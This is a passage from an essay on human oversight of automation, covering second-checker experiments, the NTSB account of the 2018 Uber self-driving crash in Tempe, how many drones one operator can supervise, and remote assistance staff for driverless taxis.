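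The newest experiments are the most favourable to a second checker. Cymek had people search simulated mammograms for a rare letter E hidden in visual noise, with some letter Fs as decoys. They had no other task, and a coloured frame signalled when they were taking too long. Sessions lasted about an hour and had 36 targets in 320 images. In the first experiment, with 60 participants and blinded checks, both inspectors in a pair worked as hard as people working alone. Single inspectors found 40 percent of the targets and pairs found 71 percent, slightly more than the 64 percent expected if the two inspectors missed targets independently. Pairs also raised more false alarms, an average of 3.0 compared with 1.6 for single inspectors.

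In the second experiment, with 57 participants, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. The marks were correct and complete for three-quarters of the session and then stopped, as if the partner had grown tired. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. In the last quarter, second inspectors found 3.05 of the nine unmarked targets, about the same as the 3.21 found by people working alone, while pairs found 6.06. First inspectors may have taken longer because they knew someone would see their marks, although the difference between them and people working alone narrowly missed statistical significance.

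One likely reason a second checker helped here, but hardly at all in the control room, is that single inspectors missed most of the targets, which left plenty for a partner to find. The absence of competing tasks may also have mattered, as it did for complacency in the 1993 flight simulation, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure. Pairs also spent about 15 seconds on each image, compared with about eight for single inspectors, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra time rather than the second person. Nobody tested how much one person would have found in 15 seconds.

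### When the first checker is a machine

An overseer who reviews a machine's work is already the second checker. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students look for defects in images of circuit boards for about 90 minutes. Half worked alone. The others believed that a robot arm had already inspected the boards, and saw its marks on the defects. The robot's inspection was staged, and the marks were correct until the last quarter of the session, when five of the 24 defects had no marks.

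Students working after the robot found 3.3 of these five defects on average, while those working alone found 4.2. But both groups uncovered nearly the whole surface of the boards, spent about the same time on them, and reported similar effort and responsibility. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the students with the robot looked at the defects they missed without properly taking them in. If so, an employer cannot detect this kind of loafing by recording which pages an overseer opened or for how long.

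The evidence for that one-defect difference is fairly weak, since it would fall just short of the usual significance threshold in a two-sided test. The difference may also reflect complacency towards a reliable machine rather than a social effect. In *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues propose the term "algorithmic loafing" for following a machine's recommendations without thinking, which largely overlaps with automation bias. The robot was still useful. A student who accepted its 19 correct marks and found 3.3 more defects would have caught 93 percent of the defects in the last quarter, whereas students working alone caught about 80 percent over the whole session.

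### Feedback and the stress of being watched

The loafing experiments provide little evidence about strain. In 2016 Cymek and colleagues asked participants how sleepy they were and how capable of performing they felt, mainly to rule out other explanations, and found no obvious link with performance. The effort ratings in the inspection studies measured how hard people thought they had tried, not how tense or exhausted they were.

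Vigilance researchers have measured strain in pairs, but on tasks where people look for signals themselves instead of checking a machine's decisions. In *Team Vigilance* (Garcia, Baldwin and colleagues, 2011), people monitored simulated drones. Teams detected more signals than single operators, and their members worked harder but reported less distress. In *The Independence And Interdependence Of Coacting Observers In Regard To Performance Efficiency* (Funke, Warm and colleagues, 2016), people watched for drones on collision courses, either alone or alongside another observer who worked independently. The pairs detected more signals and finished less distressed than lone observers, although the researchers had feared that people would worry about seeming less competent than their partner. Workload on the NASA-TLX did not differ significantly between pairs and lone observers.

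Claypoole and Szalma (2018), in *Independent Coactors May Improve Performance And Lower Workload*, found a slightly different result among 100 people who watched for 24 minutes. Those who had another person (an actor) working independently beside them raised fewer false alarms and reported lower workload, but no less stress. Working beside someone therefore seems to make watching somewhat easier, though the results of the three studies differ on whether it affects workload, stress or both. It is uncertain how far this applies to pairs who share responsibility for an automated system.

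Individual feedback is the best-supported remedy for loafing, but it could bring back some of the strain. An overseer who knows that a manager will see every missed fault has more reason to check and also more reason to worry, especially if he or she cannot control the pace of work. *Examining Social Facilitation In Vigilance* tested whether a supervisor's presence has this effect, hypothesizing that performance would improve but workload and stress might rise. Claypoole's doctoral dissertation, *Understanding Human Performance and Social Presence* (2018), concluded that the presence of others could improve performance and sometimes reduce perceived workload, so the trade-off is not inevitable. However, the participants in the 2018 loafing experiments expected one round of feedback from a researcher they need never see again. Those experiments do not show how an employee whose error rate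 affects next year's contract would feel or perform after six months.

Feedback also depends on having faults to detect. If a system fails only twice a year, there is almost no record of how well its overseers detect faults, and counting their checks would not have revealed the problem in the robot study. An employer could insert known faults, as airports do with fake weapons in X-ray images, and show each overseer privately which ones they caught. Private results might keep people checking with less of the fear that a ranking causes, but these experiments did not compare private feedback with feedback that a manager also sees.

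Most participants in the loafing studies were students who worked for an hour or two, often with a partner who was a stranger or did not really share the task. Real colleagues might loaf less because they know and respect each other, or more because they have learned to rely on each other. Laboratory participants also know that researchers are recording what they do, which tends to keep them working. Onnasch, the senior researcher on the robot study, predicts much greater losses of motivation on long, routine shifts with little feedback (Brewer Gillham, 2023, *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*).

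The experiments compare two people with one, but an employer who can afford two could also have them take half-hour turns instead of watching together. Each would then get the rest that restored detection in Mackworth's test. Only one person would be checking at any moment, but it would be clear who was responsible. Which arrangement catches more failures probably depends on whether people miss them mainly because the failures are hard to see, in which case a second opinion helps, or because the watcher is tired, in which case rest helps.

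## The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

Uber put two employees in each of its self-driving test cars until the autumn of 2017, when it cut the crew to one. About five months later, on the night of March 18, 2018, one of the cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The lone operator had been looking down at a phone.

The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates the causes of transport accidents but does not assign legal fault. Its investigators had video of the operator, the car's data and phone records, so they could reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in detail. The records also show how the work changed when operators began working alone, although one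 crash cannot show how often lone operators fail compared with pairs.

### From two operators to one

One of the two employees sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, ready to take over. The other, called an event tagger, sat in the front passenger seat, followed the car's path on a laptop, and took notes for the engineers on anything unusual. The person responsible for emergencies therefore had no competing duty. The results of the 1993 experiment on complacency would support this arrangement.

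In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the driver. It had fitted the cars with a tablet that let operators log an event with one or two touches, and it told the NTSB that one person could now do both. The change also let the company run more test cars. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, saw complacency in this decision too, since Uber had dropped the observer partly because testing was going well.

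The remaining operator had to:

- watch the road and the behaviour of the automated system;
- keep both hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake;
- take control in an emergency;
- log unusual events on the tablet and, after taking control, record whether the situation had been hazardous.

Logging had become easier, but operators now had to look away from the road occasionally to do it. They could drive for up to 10 hours, with a break required after four and a half hours of continuous driving and recommended after two and a half. Even the recommended interval was several times longer than the half-hour within which detection usually declines in vigilance experiments. The NTSB did not report any ratings of workload or stress, so its evidence that the combined job was harder comes only from the list of duties.

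Uber encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke safety rules, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Managers could check video from a camera facing the driver, but they usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. A lone operator had no colleague in the car to make such a report, so removing the second employee probably weakened the video checks too, even though the cameras stayed in place.

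### The last six seconds

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was on her second lap of an 11.2-mile test route that she had completed 73 times in automated mode. The car had driven itself for the past 19 minutes without requiring anything from her. It was travelling at about 44 miles per hour when its radar first detected Herzberg.

| Time before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | Drove at about 44 mph | Looked down |
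| 5.6 seconds | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 seconds | Switched between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", and predicted no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.5 seconds | Placed an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Predicted a collision and began suppressing its brakes, with no alert | Still looking down |
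| About 1 second | Continued to suppress its brakes | Looked up |
| 0.2 seconds | Sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | Gave up control when she steered | Steered left, at 39 mph |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The system's designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Each time the system reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily into the car's path.

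Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay, called action suppression, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the system would recheck the hazard or the operator would take over. No alert sounded when the delay began, so the operator had to notice the danger unaided. After that, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid a collision within its braking limits. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gently, rather than brake hard to soften the impact.

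The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which Uber had disabled during automated driving, partly because its radar might interfere with Uber's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with the system switched on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber's design therefore relied on the operator when its software failed, and Uber had decided to put only one operator in the car.

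### Why the operator was not watching

Vasquez looked down towards the centre console for 34 percent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road one lap earlier. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. Records from a streaming service showed that a television programme had been playing on her account since 9:16 p.m., before the car reached a public road.

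The NTSB found no evidence that Vasquez was tired, and she was trained and experienced. The extra logging did not distract her either, because she had not touched the tablet for 19 minutes. Overload is therefore a poor explanation. The NTSB called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and she could well have learned to trust the car over 73 laps. However, nobody measured her trust, and the programme was playing before the trip began. Someone who expected to be bored, or who had got used to breaking the rule, would have looked the same on camera. Unlike the participants in the 1993 experiment, Vasquez seems to have brought the competing task with her.

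The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber had no dedicated safety manager. Its managers seldom watched the videos and kept records only of checks that found a violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine, although its own policy called for dismissal. It is impossible to tell from these cases how common phone use was, because nobody recorded the total number of checks. Nor is it possible to tell whether phone use rose after Uber changed from two-person crews to lone operators, because the count combines months from both periods. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos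 before the crash, and she had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

### Would a second person have prevented it?

The NTSB concluded that removing the second operator had increased the demands on the remaining one and taken away a safeguard. It said a second person could spot hazards, and that their presence would remind the driver to pay attention. In this crash, the reminder would probably have mattered more than the help with spotting hazards.

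A colleague in the next seat would almost certainly have noticed a television programme that played for 39 minutes, and Vasquez would have known that. This kind of safeguard can work even if the colleague is not good at watching for rare events, but the colleague must be willing to object. It also works only for visible lapses, because a passenger cannot tell when a driver who is facing the road has stopped paying attention to it.

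Spotting Herzberg in time would have been harder. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds. Vasquez began to steer about a second after she looked up. If she had responded to a shout just as quickly, a passenger would have had less than a second to see Herzberg and call out. The passenger might have had about a second and a half, since braking 1.4 seconds before impact avoided Herzberg in most of Volvo's simulations, partly because slowing down gave her time to walk clear.

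The tagger's main job was to follow the car on a laptop and make notes, so the tagger might also have been looking down. A similarly busy co-pilot did not reliably help crews in the flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues. Two operators who both watch the road might each rely on the other, as people did in experiments on social loafing. A second operator would have taken over the logging and made the driver much more likely to be caught using a phone, but would not have guaranteed that somebody saw Herzberg in time.

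### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with two people in each car. The person in the driver's seat now only watched the road and took over when necessary. The other, in the passenger seat, did the logging and acted as a second monitor. Both had training in communicating with each other. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a compulsory break after two.

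A new camera system tracked where the driver was looking. If they looked away for several seconds, it sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. Uber described this as a coaching tool. It could catch lapses that a colleague might miss or forgive, but it also meant that a manager might see every long glance away. The NTSB did not examine whether drivers found this stressful.

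Uber also made large changes to the car. It removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking even when this could only make a collision less severe, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. If the simulation is right, the new software would have prevented her death even with an inattentive operator.

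Uber made these changes at about the same time. It also cut its top testing speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour and confined the cars to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so its later safety record could not show how much the second operator contributed. The NTSB said only that the new staffing and monitoring had begun to address the problems. Pennsylvania officials, who said the crash had influenced them, issued guidance in July 2018 asking companies that tested above 25 miles per hour to use a second operator or give a lone operator enhanced training. By late 2019, every company testing in the state used two operators.

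### Blame and the last person in the chain

Prosecutors had declined to charge Uber, but they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. Streetsblog USA's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported that safety advocates objected to holding only the person at the wheel accountable. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

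At the hearing, the prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. That was her most important duty, but Uber had given her others. Her lawyer argued that a crash had been inevitable once Uber sent her out without a second employee. The defence also said that she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the television programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. This account conflicts with the NTSB's reconstruction and with her earlier statement to investigators that she had been using the tablet.

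*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the human operator nearest to a failure can absorb the blame for it despite having had limited control, which protects the reputation of the technology. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In one of Elish's earlier examples, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, news coverage blamed the reactor operators, although poor control-room design and neglected maintenance had helped to cause the accident. In Tempe, the police chief suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault, and coverage soon turned to the operator.

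The concept fits Vasquez only in part. She had no say over the disabled brakes, the missing alert or the size of the crew. But she could have put the phone away, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, so there was some basis for blaming her. The stronger criticism is that only she was criminally punished, although the NTSB had found that her employer also contributed.

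Elish wrote about public blame, not stress, but the two are related. An operator who expects to be held personally responsible for a machine's failure has a lot at stake even on an uneventful shift, and little control over how the system works or who helps watch it. Vasquez was sentenced more than five years after the crash. Splitting the roles reduces this burden less than it reduces the workload, because the person in the driver's seat is still the last one who can brake.

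### Test operators in 2026

Companies still use in-car operators while they develop a system, then remove them when they judge it ready. Nuro, which is developing a robotaxi with Uber and the carmaker Lucid, tested its cars around the clock from December 2025 with a safety operator in the driver's seat. *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Nuro began tests with that seat empty in the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2026. Nuro was one of six companies permitted to test without a driver in California.

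The work can also be physically hard on operators. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports that sudden braking and unpredictable manoeuvres have injured test drivers at the robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox, and that some needed months off work. Uber's engineers had feared such violent manoeuvres when they chose to suppress braking. A car that brakes readily depends less on its operator's attention, but the operator may be hurt when it brakes for a false alarm.

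Human oversight continues when a test car has no operator inside. The NTSB noted in 2019 that California required companies testing such cars to monitor their status remotely at all times.

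## One operator, or a team, supervising several drones

Armed forces have long been interested in having one person supervise several vehicles. In 2008, when Cummings and Mitchell published *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, it still took several people to operate one drone, but the US Defense Department wanted a single operator to control many. In earlier simulations, people had managed anywhere from one aircraft to 12. The range is wide because flying by hand takes nearly all of a person's attention, whereas an operator who only sets goals and corrects mistakes can leave each aircraft alone for a while.

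### How many machines one person can supervise

In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood used the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can operate at once. Researchers usually estimate it from neglect time, which is how long a robot runs acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator then needs to put it right.

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

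Suppose a drone flies well on its own for 12 minutes and then needs two minutes of attention. During those 12 minutes, the operator can help six other drones for two minutes each, so the fan-out (the number of drones one operator can supervise) is seven.

This assumes that the operator always turns to a drone at the moment it needs help. In practice it may have to wait, either because the operator is busy with another drone or because the operator has not noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added waiting time to the formula:

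fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

In the example, modest delays reduce the number of drones by more than half.

| | Neglect time | Interaction time | Waiting time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting | 12 min | 2 min | 0 min | 7 |
| Each drone queues for a minute | 12 min | 2 min | 1 min | 5 |
| Each problem also goes unnoticed for three minutes | 12 min | 2 min | 4 min | 3 |

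Cummings and Mitchell measured real delays by having 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, supervise four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Each person did an easier and a harder half-hour session. Failure to notice that a drone needed help accounted for 63 percent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one. Including the delays from the harder session lowered their estimates of fan-out by 36 to 67 percent.

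The size of the drop depended on the software. It was smallest when the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another version highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested ways to spread out the work. People using it became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they overlooked drones in trouble and could not effectively control their four drones. Only three people used each version, so the ranking is uncertain, but a tool meant to relieve operators can take up their attention instead.

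Cummings and Mitchell offered the formula as an upper limit, not a prediction. It applies to identical drones that work independently, and it does not specify how much of each intervention the operator spends remembering what that drone was doing. It also counts a drone's waiting time as work for the operator. In the last row of the table, each drone has an 18-minute cycle, and three drones together need only six minutes of help in that time. A manager who looked at how busy the operator was would see plenty of spare time, even though every drone was waiting four minutes for attention.

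### The 70 percent limit

Utilisation is the fraction of working time an overseer spends on requests. Seven drones that never waited would keep the operator in the example busy all the time. Researchers often give 70 percent as the level above which performance suffers. Five drones would occupy the operator for 10 of every 14 minutes, or 71 percent of the time, so this limit would reduce the number from seven to about five even if no drone had to wait.

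*Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control Task* (Lee, Kolling and Lewis, 2011) traces the figure to a 1978 study by Schmidt. In Schmidt's queueing model of air traffic control, average delays rose rapidly as controllers' utilisation went from 65 to 75 percent. Delays grow like this in any queue when whoever serves it has little spare time, so the result would hold even for controllers who never tired or made mistakes.

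Later experiments came closer to identifying a limit on operators' workload. In 2007, Cummings and Guerlain found that people redirecting simulated cruise missiles did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Cummings and other colleagues found the same effect in 2010 among people supervising several drones with planning software. In *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2010), Donmez, Nehme and Cummings studied 74 people in charge of a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. Vehicles waited longer for attention when operators were busier, and a computer simulation predicted performance more accurately when it included this relationship.

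An experiment by Lee, Kolling and Lewis showed no sudden change at 70 percent utilisation, although they called the 70 percent finding robust. They had 28 students set the speeds of simulated aircraft to prevent collisions. The students alternated between breaks of about 8 to 30 seconds and work periods of 75 seconds to four minutes, which kept them busy about 90 percent of the time overall. Within each cycle, the chance of an error rose in roughly a straight line, from about 28 percent at one-third utilisation to 36 percent at 90 percent. But the researchers counted utilisation from the start of the latest break, so it kept rising while a student worked. Some of the extra errors may therefore have been caused by the time since the last break.

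Short, frequent breaks and longer, rarer ones led to similar error rates, and errors did not build up over trials of up to 20 minutes. This is encouraging for planning breaks within a busy hour, but trials this short provide little evidence about performance in the sixth hour of a shift.

A planner could reasonably treat an operator being busy 70 percent of the time as a warning sign, though people don't suddenly fail at that point. The evidence for this threshold is a queueing model and a few simulations, most of them by Cummings and her associates. Staying below it doesn't make a job safe, because an operator can also have too little to do.

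### Drone operators with little to do

In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) tested how people supervise several drones when they have little to do. Thirty people sat in groups of three in a mock control room for four hours, each supervising a separate simulated mission. The software prompted them to review its plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group.

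The required work took up only about 2 percent of the operators' time, but they kept themselves busy for about 11 percent. They created extra searches and revised plans without being asked, and all three groups were about equally active. They were distracted for 44 percent of the session, mostly by phones, books, homework and email. One operator slept for nearly half an hour. The share of time they spent concentrating on the screen fell over the first three hours and then levelled off.

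The woman with the highest score concentrated for most of the session. The runner-up scored only 1 percent lower despite being distracted for almost a third of it, because he returned to the screen just often enough to help the automation when needed. The experiment gives weak support for the interpretation in MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag* that a little distraction improves performance. The researchers did not assign anyone to be distracted, and across the whole group, people who concentrated more tended to do slightly better (a correlation of 0.37, just short of the usual threshold for significance).

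Busywork had mixed effects. People who intervened more often found and destroyed targets faster, but their drones were worse at keeping track of targets, which the software did best when left alone. They also answered questions from the simulated command centre less accurately. An employer who wants to keep operators alert might do better to give them useful work away from the controls, or to have two people take short turns. The runner-up informally did something similar by looking away and coming back, but nobody was watching while he looked away.

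### Separate robots or shared robots

Two operators supervising a large group of drones can each take half, as air traffic controllers take separate sectors of airspace, or they can share responsibility for all of them. Splitting the group gives each operator fewer drones to watch, while sharing it should even out the workload and let each operator catch what the other misses.

In *Process and performance in human-robot teams*, Lewis, Lee and colleagues (2011) had pairs of operators supervise 24 robots in a simulated search for disaster victims. The operators either took 12 robots each or shared all 24. Some pairs planned the robots' routes themselves, while others left this to software. Automatic route planning improved results, but operators showed signs of being less aware of what was happening. Sharing the robots made no significant difference to performance but slightly lowered workload.

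Other reports from the same group of researchers differ on whether it is better for operators to share robots or each have their own. *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2009) found that operators with their own robots searched slightly more ground but did not find more victims. *Teams organization and performance in multi-human/multi-robot teams* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2010) reported results in favour of sharing, while *Teams for Teams* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2010) called the effects "equivocal". The experiments were so similar that some of the reports may cover the same participants, so they should not count as independent evidence.

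The 2010 report that favoured sharing also describes what pairs did when they could organise themselves. Some shared control of every robot, some had one person lead while the other assisted, and some divided the robots between them. Pairs given a shared queue can therefore end up working separate caseloads, which may help explain why the differences were small.

The clearest results on workload come from *Teamwork in Controlling Multiple Robots* (Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli, 2012), in which 24 pairs of people each did three 25-minute sessions of the same search task. Operators with separate robots could see where their partner's robots were but not what those robots' cameras showed. Operators who shared robots could see every camera and take over any robot their partner wasn't using.

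| Average per session | Separate robots | Shared robots |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent talking | 53 seconds | 178 seconds |
| Time spent steering robots by hand | 1,167 seconds | 1,055 seconds |
| Victim markers deleted | 6.0 | 8.3 |

The two arrangements did not differ significantly in the number of victims found, the number missed or the area explored. Pairs who shared spent about two minutes longer talking and about two minutes less steering, so conversation seems to have replaced some of the searching. The talking may have been worthwhile, because among these pairs, those who talked more put fewer markers in the wrong place. The extra deletions suggest that partners were correcting each other, although some of the deleted markers would have been duplicates.

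People who shared robots reported lower workload on the NASA-TLX, particularly less effort and frustration. Sharing mainly helped the more burdened member of each pair. The higher of the two partners' scores was significantly lower when they shared robots, but the pair's average was not. Gao and colleagues suggest that stronger operators took on some of their partner's work, and that people with separate robots felt under pressure because nobody else would spot a victim they missed.

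Partners who shared also differed more in how many victims each found. Help between partners explains this better than social loafing does, because loafing should have made the harder-working partner's load heavier, and the highest workload in each pair went down. *Modeling teamwork in supervisory control of multiple robots* describes a computer simulation of the pairs that became significantly more accurate once it included "backup", meaning that one operator steps in for another.

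Gao and colleagues also tested an alert that appeared when an operator had spent more than 30 seconds on one robot. When the alert only suggested moving on, operators with separate robots took an average of 88 seconds to mark a victim who had come into view, compared with 103 seconds without alerts. When the software forced them to switch to another robot, they took 129 seconds. Some participants found the forced switch annoying, and operators probably lost time working out what the new robot was doing.

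Sharing therefore reduced strain without improving or worsening detection. An employer could reasonably choose it just to reduce strain on staff, at least for pairs who can talk to each other. These experiments do not show whether the benefit would hold in a group of ten, where each person has far more colleagues to keep track of.

### Specialists or generalists

Teams can also divide the work by role. *Designing for Robust and Effective Teamwork in Human-Agent Teams* (Gao, Cummings and Solovey, 2015) analysed an experiment in which ten three-person teams each ran simulated rescue missions with nine vehicles. They had to send a scout to identify each unknown contact on a map, then a second vehicle to drop aid to a friendly contact or destroy a hostile one. In specialist teams, one person controlled all the scouts, another all the rescue vehicles and the third all the armed ones. In generalist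 teams, each person had one vehicle of each kind. Contacts appeared either every 30 seconds or in two waves.

Specialist teams dealt with contacts faster overall. They did better when contacts arrived steadily, while generalist teams did better when contacts arrived in waves. Specialists cannot easily help one another when work piles up for one role. For example, if four friendly contacts need aid at once, the person controlling the scouts cannot provide it.

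Generalists were more flexible but spent more of their effort working out who would do what. In a session with 16 contacts, they sent more than one vehicle to the same contact almost 17 times on average, compared with about 10 times in specialist teams. Two generalists also tried to deal with the same contact at once more than three times per session, which never happened among specialists. In one generalist team, an operator had three idle vehicles while a contact on the map went unclaimed. Each person had either assumed what the others were doing or had to ask.

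Talking more could reduce this waste, but it took time. Teams that exchanged more typed messages left contacts unclaimed for shorter periods but did not finish significantly faster overall. Gao and colleagues therefore tried showing people directly which contacts were claimed. In a second experiment, 72 participants worked in generalist teams of three, with and without a display that made claimed contacts small and white and listed the unclaimed ones.

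| Generalist teams | Ordinary screen | Both additions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to deal with a contact | 292 seconds | 242 seconds |
| Messages sent per session | 13.8 | 5.0 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0 to 100) | 49.8 | 45.9 |

The additions made teams faster and slightly lowered workload. Few changes to the division of oversight have improved both. The second experiment had no specialist teams, and its participants used lower-resolution screens, so it cannot show whether well-informed generalists would match specialists. Gao and colleagues also gave no workload ratings for the first experiment, so it is unclear whether specialising is more or less tiring.

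Running experiments for every possible team would be slow and expensive, so researchers also simulate the operators. Mekdeci and Cummings (2009), in *Modeling multiple human operators in the supervisory control of heterogeneous unmanned vehicles*, represented each person as a server in a queue and distributed incoming tasks according to the team's structure. Their simulation reproduced the results of specialist and generalist teams within a 95 percent confidence interval, whether tasks arrived steadily or unevenly. They wanted more data before relying on it for predictions, which is sensible because reproducing known results is easier than forecasting how a new team will perform.

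### Exhaustion among drone crews

Participants in all these experiments finished after a few hours. Operators of the US Air Force's Predator drone worked shifts of up to 12 hours, according to MIT News, and might watch one building for days, weeks or months in case a suspect appeared.

In surveys of Air Force drone crews in the early 2010s, the military psychologist Wayne Chappelle and colleagues found that a substantial minority were emotionally exhausted, a sign of burnout. Crew members mostly attributed their stress to how the Air Force organised their work, especially too few staff, long hours and shift work. They mentioned these more often than exposure to combat.

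The three complaints are consistent with one another, although exhausted people may judge their working conditions more harshly. When a unit is short of staff and its missions continue around the clock, the remaining people must work longer, with less time to recover. Crews also have little control over these conditions, and in Karasek's account low control makes heavy demands more harmful.

Fan-out and utilisation describe how much an operator can handle at one time, so they do not measure whether a unit has enough people to cover nights, leave and illness. Allowing each operator to supervise more drones would relieve crews only if the Air Force used the time saved to shorten shifts. If it reduced the number of operators instead, the remaining operators would work the same hours and be responsible for more aircraft. Sharing drones within a shift could even out busy periods but would not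 give anyone more days off.

### Newer systems

Estimating fan-out requires knowing how long a machine can run unattended. This was easy to establish for the simulated drones of 2008 because the researchers had programmed their behaviour. It is harder for military systems built on AI agents, such as Agent Network, which the US Department of War launched in June 2026 to scan intelligence continuously and present commanders with options. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 practices for testing military systems and concluded that some behaviour emerges only when agents work together and with their operators, so tests of individual agents can miss it. A neglect time measured with one agent may therefore be too long for a group, especially if agents pass a mistake to one another before the operator looks. Richard and colleagues did not assess how well people can supervise such systems, but they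 consider this question a priority for research.

Similar estimates now exist for road vehicles. The IoT M2M Council's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor?* describes a study in which having one person supervise five vehicles kept operations efficient without overwhelming that person. As with drones, that number would fall if the vehicles needed help more often or each request took longer to resolve.

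## Remote staff who assist driverless taxis

A driverless taxi has no operator on board, but a person in an office can help it. When the car's software can't reliably determine how to proceed, for example because roadworks block the lane, it sends a request to a remote agent. The agent looks at the view from the car's cameras and answers a question or suggests a path. The software keeps driving the car and can reject the advice.

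In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how they staff remote assistance. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, likened the job at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, to that of a dispatcher advising a human driver. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, rejected a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers in *Advice, not control* (2026). It wrote that those dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish, whereas its own agents do not continuously monitor any vehicle.

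Waymo then had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. That is far more vehicles per person than any drone operator handled in the earlier experiments, and is possible only because an agent typically spends seconds on a request. About half the agents worked in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest in two cities in the Philippines. The 70 included a separate team, all in the United States, for crashes and other serious events. The ratio may have changed since, because Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, put the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 cars by October.

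### Answering requests instead of watching

The vigilance decrement should matter much less for remote agents than for Uber's in-car operators, who had to notice failures themselves, because a remote agent learns of a problem when a request arrives. According to Waymo's reply to Markey, agents wait in a "work assignment pool", and software matches each request to a free agent with the right certification. The agent may simply have to check that the car is clean, or may have to find a way around an obstacle. The agent then returns to the pool, and the next request can come from any other car.

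Responding to requests for help is less monotonous than monitoring vehicles, but agents have only seconds to understand a scene they have not been following. They also cannot choose when requests arrive. The robotaxi companies Waymo and Motional judge staff partly by how quickly they deal with requests, which gives agents a reason to hurry.

The requests may also get harder. Motional told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent now, because its cars had become better at getting around them. It did not say how many requests remained. If software takes over the routine requests, agents will get fewer requests, but a larger share of them will be puzzling, much as Bainbridge would have predicted.

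This arrangement has a serious gap, because an agent can help only if the car's software registers uncertainty and sends a request. Uber's software predicted no collision with Elaine Herzberg until just over a second before impact, and a similar error made today without registering uncertainty would produce no request. The companies say the car must avoid collisions by itself, so remote agents are not a safeguard against that kind of failure.

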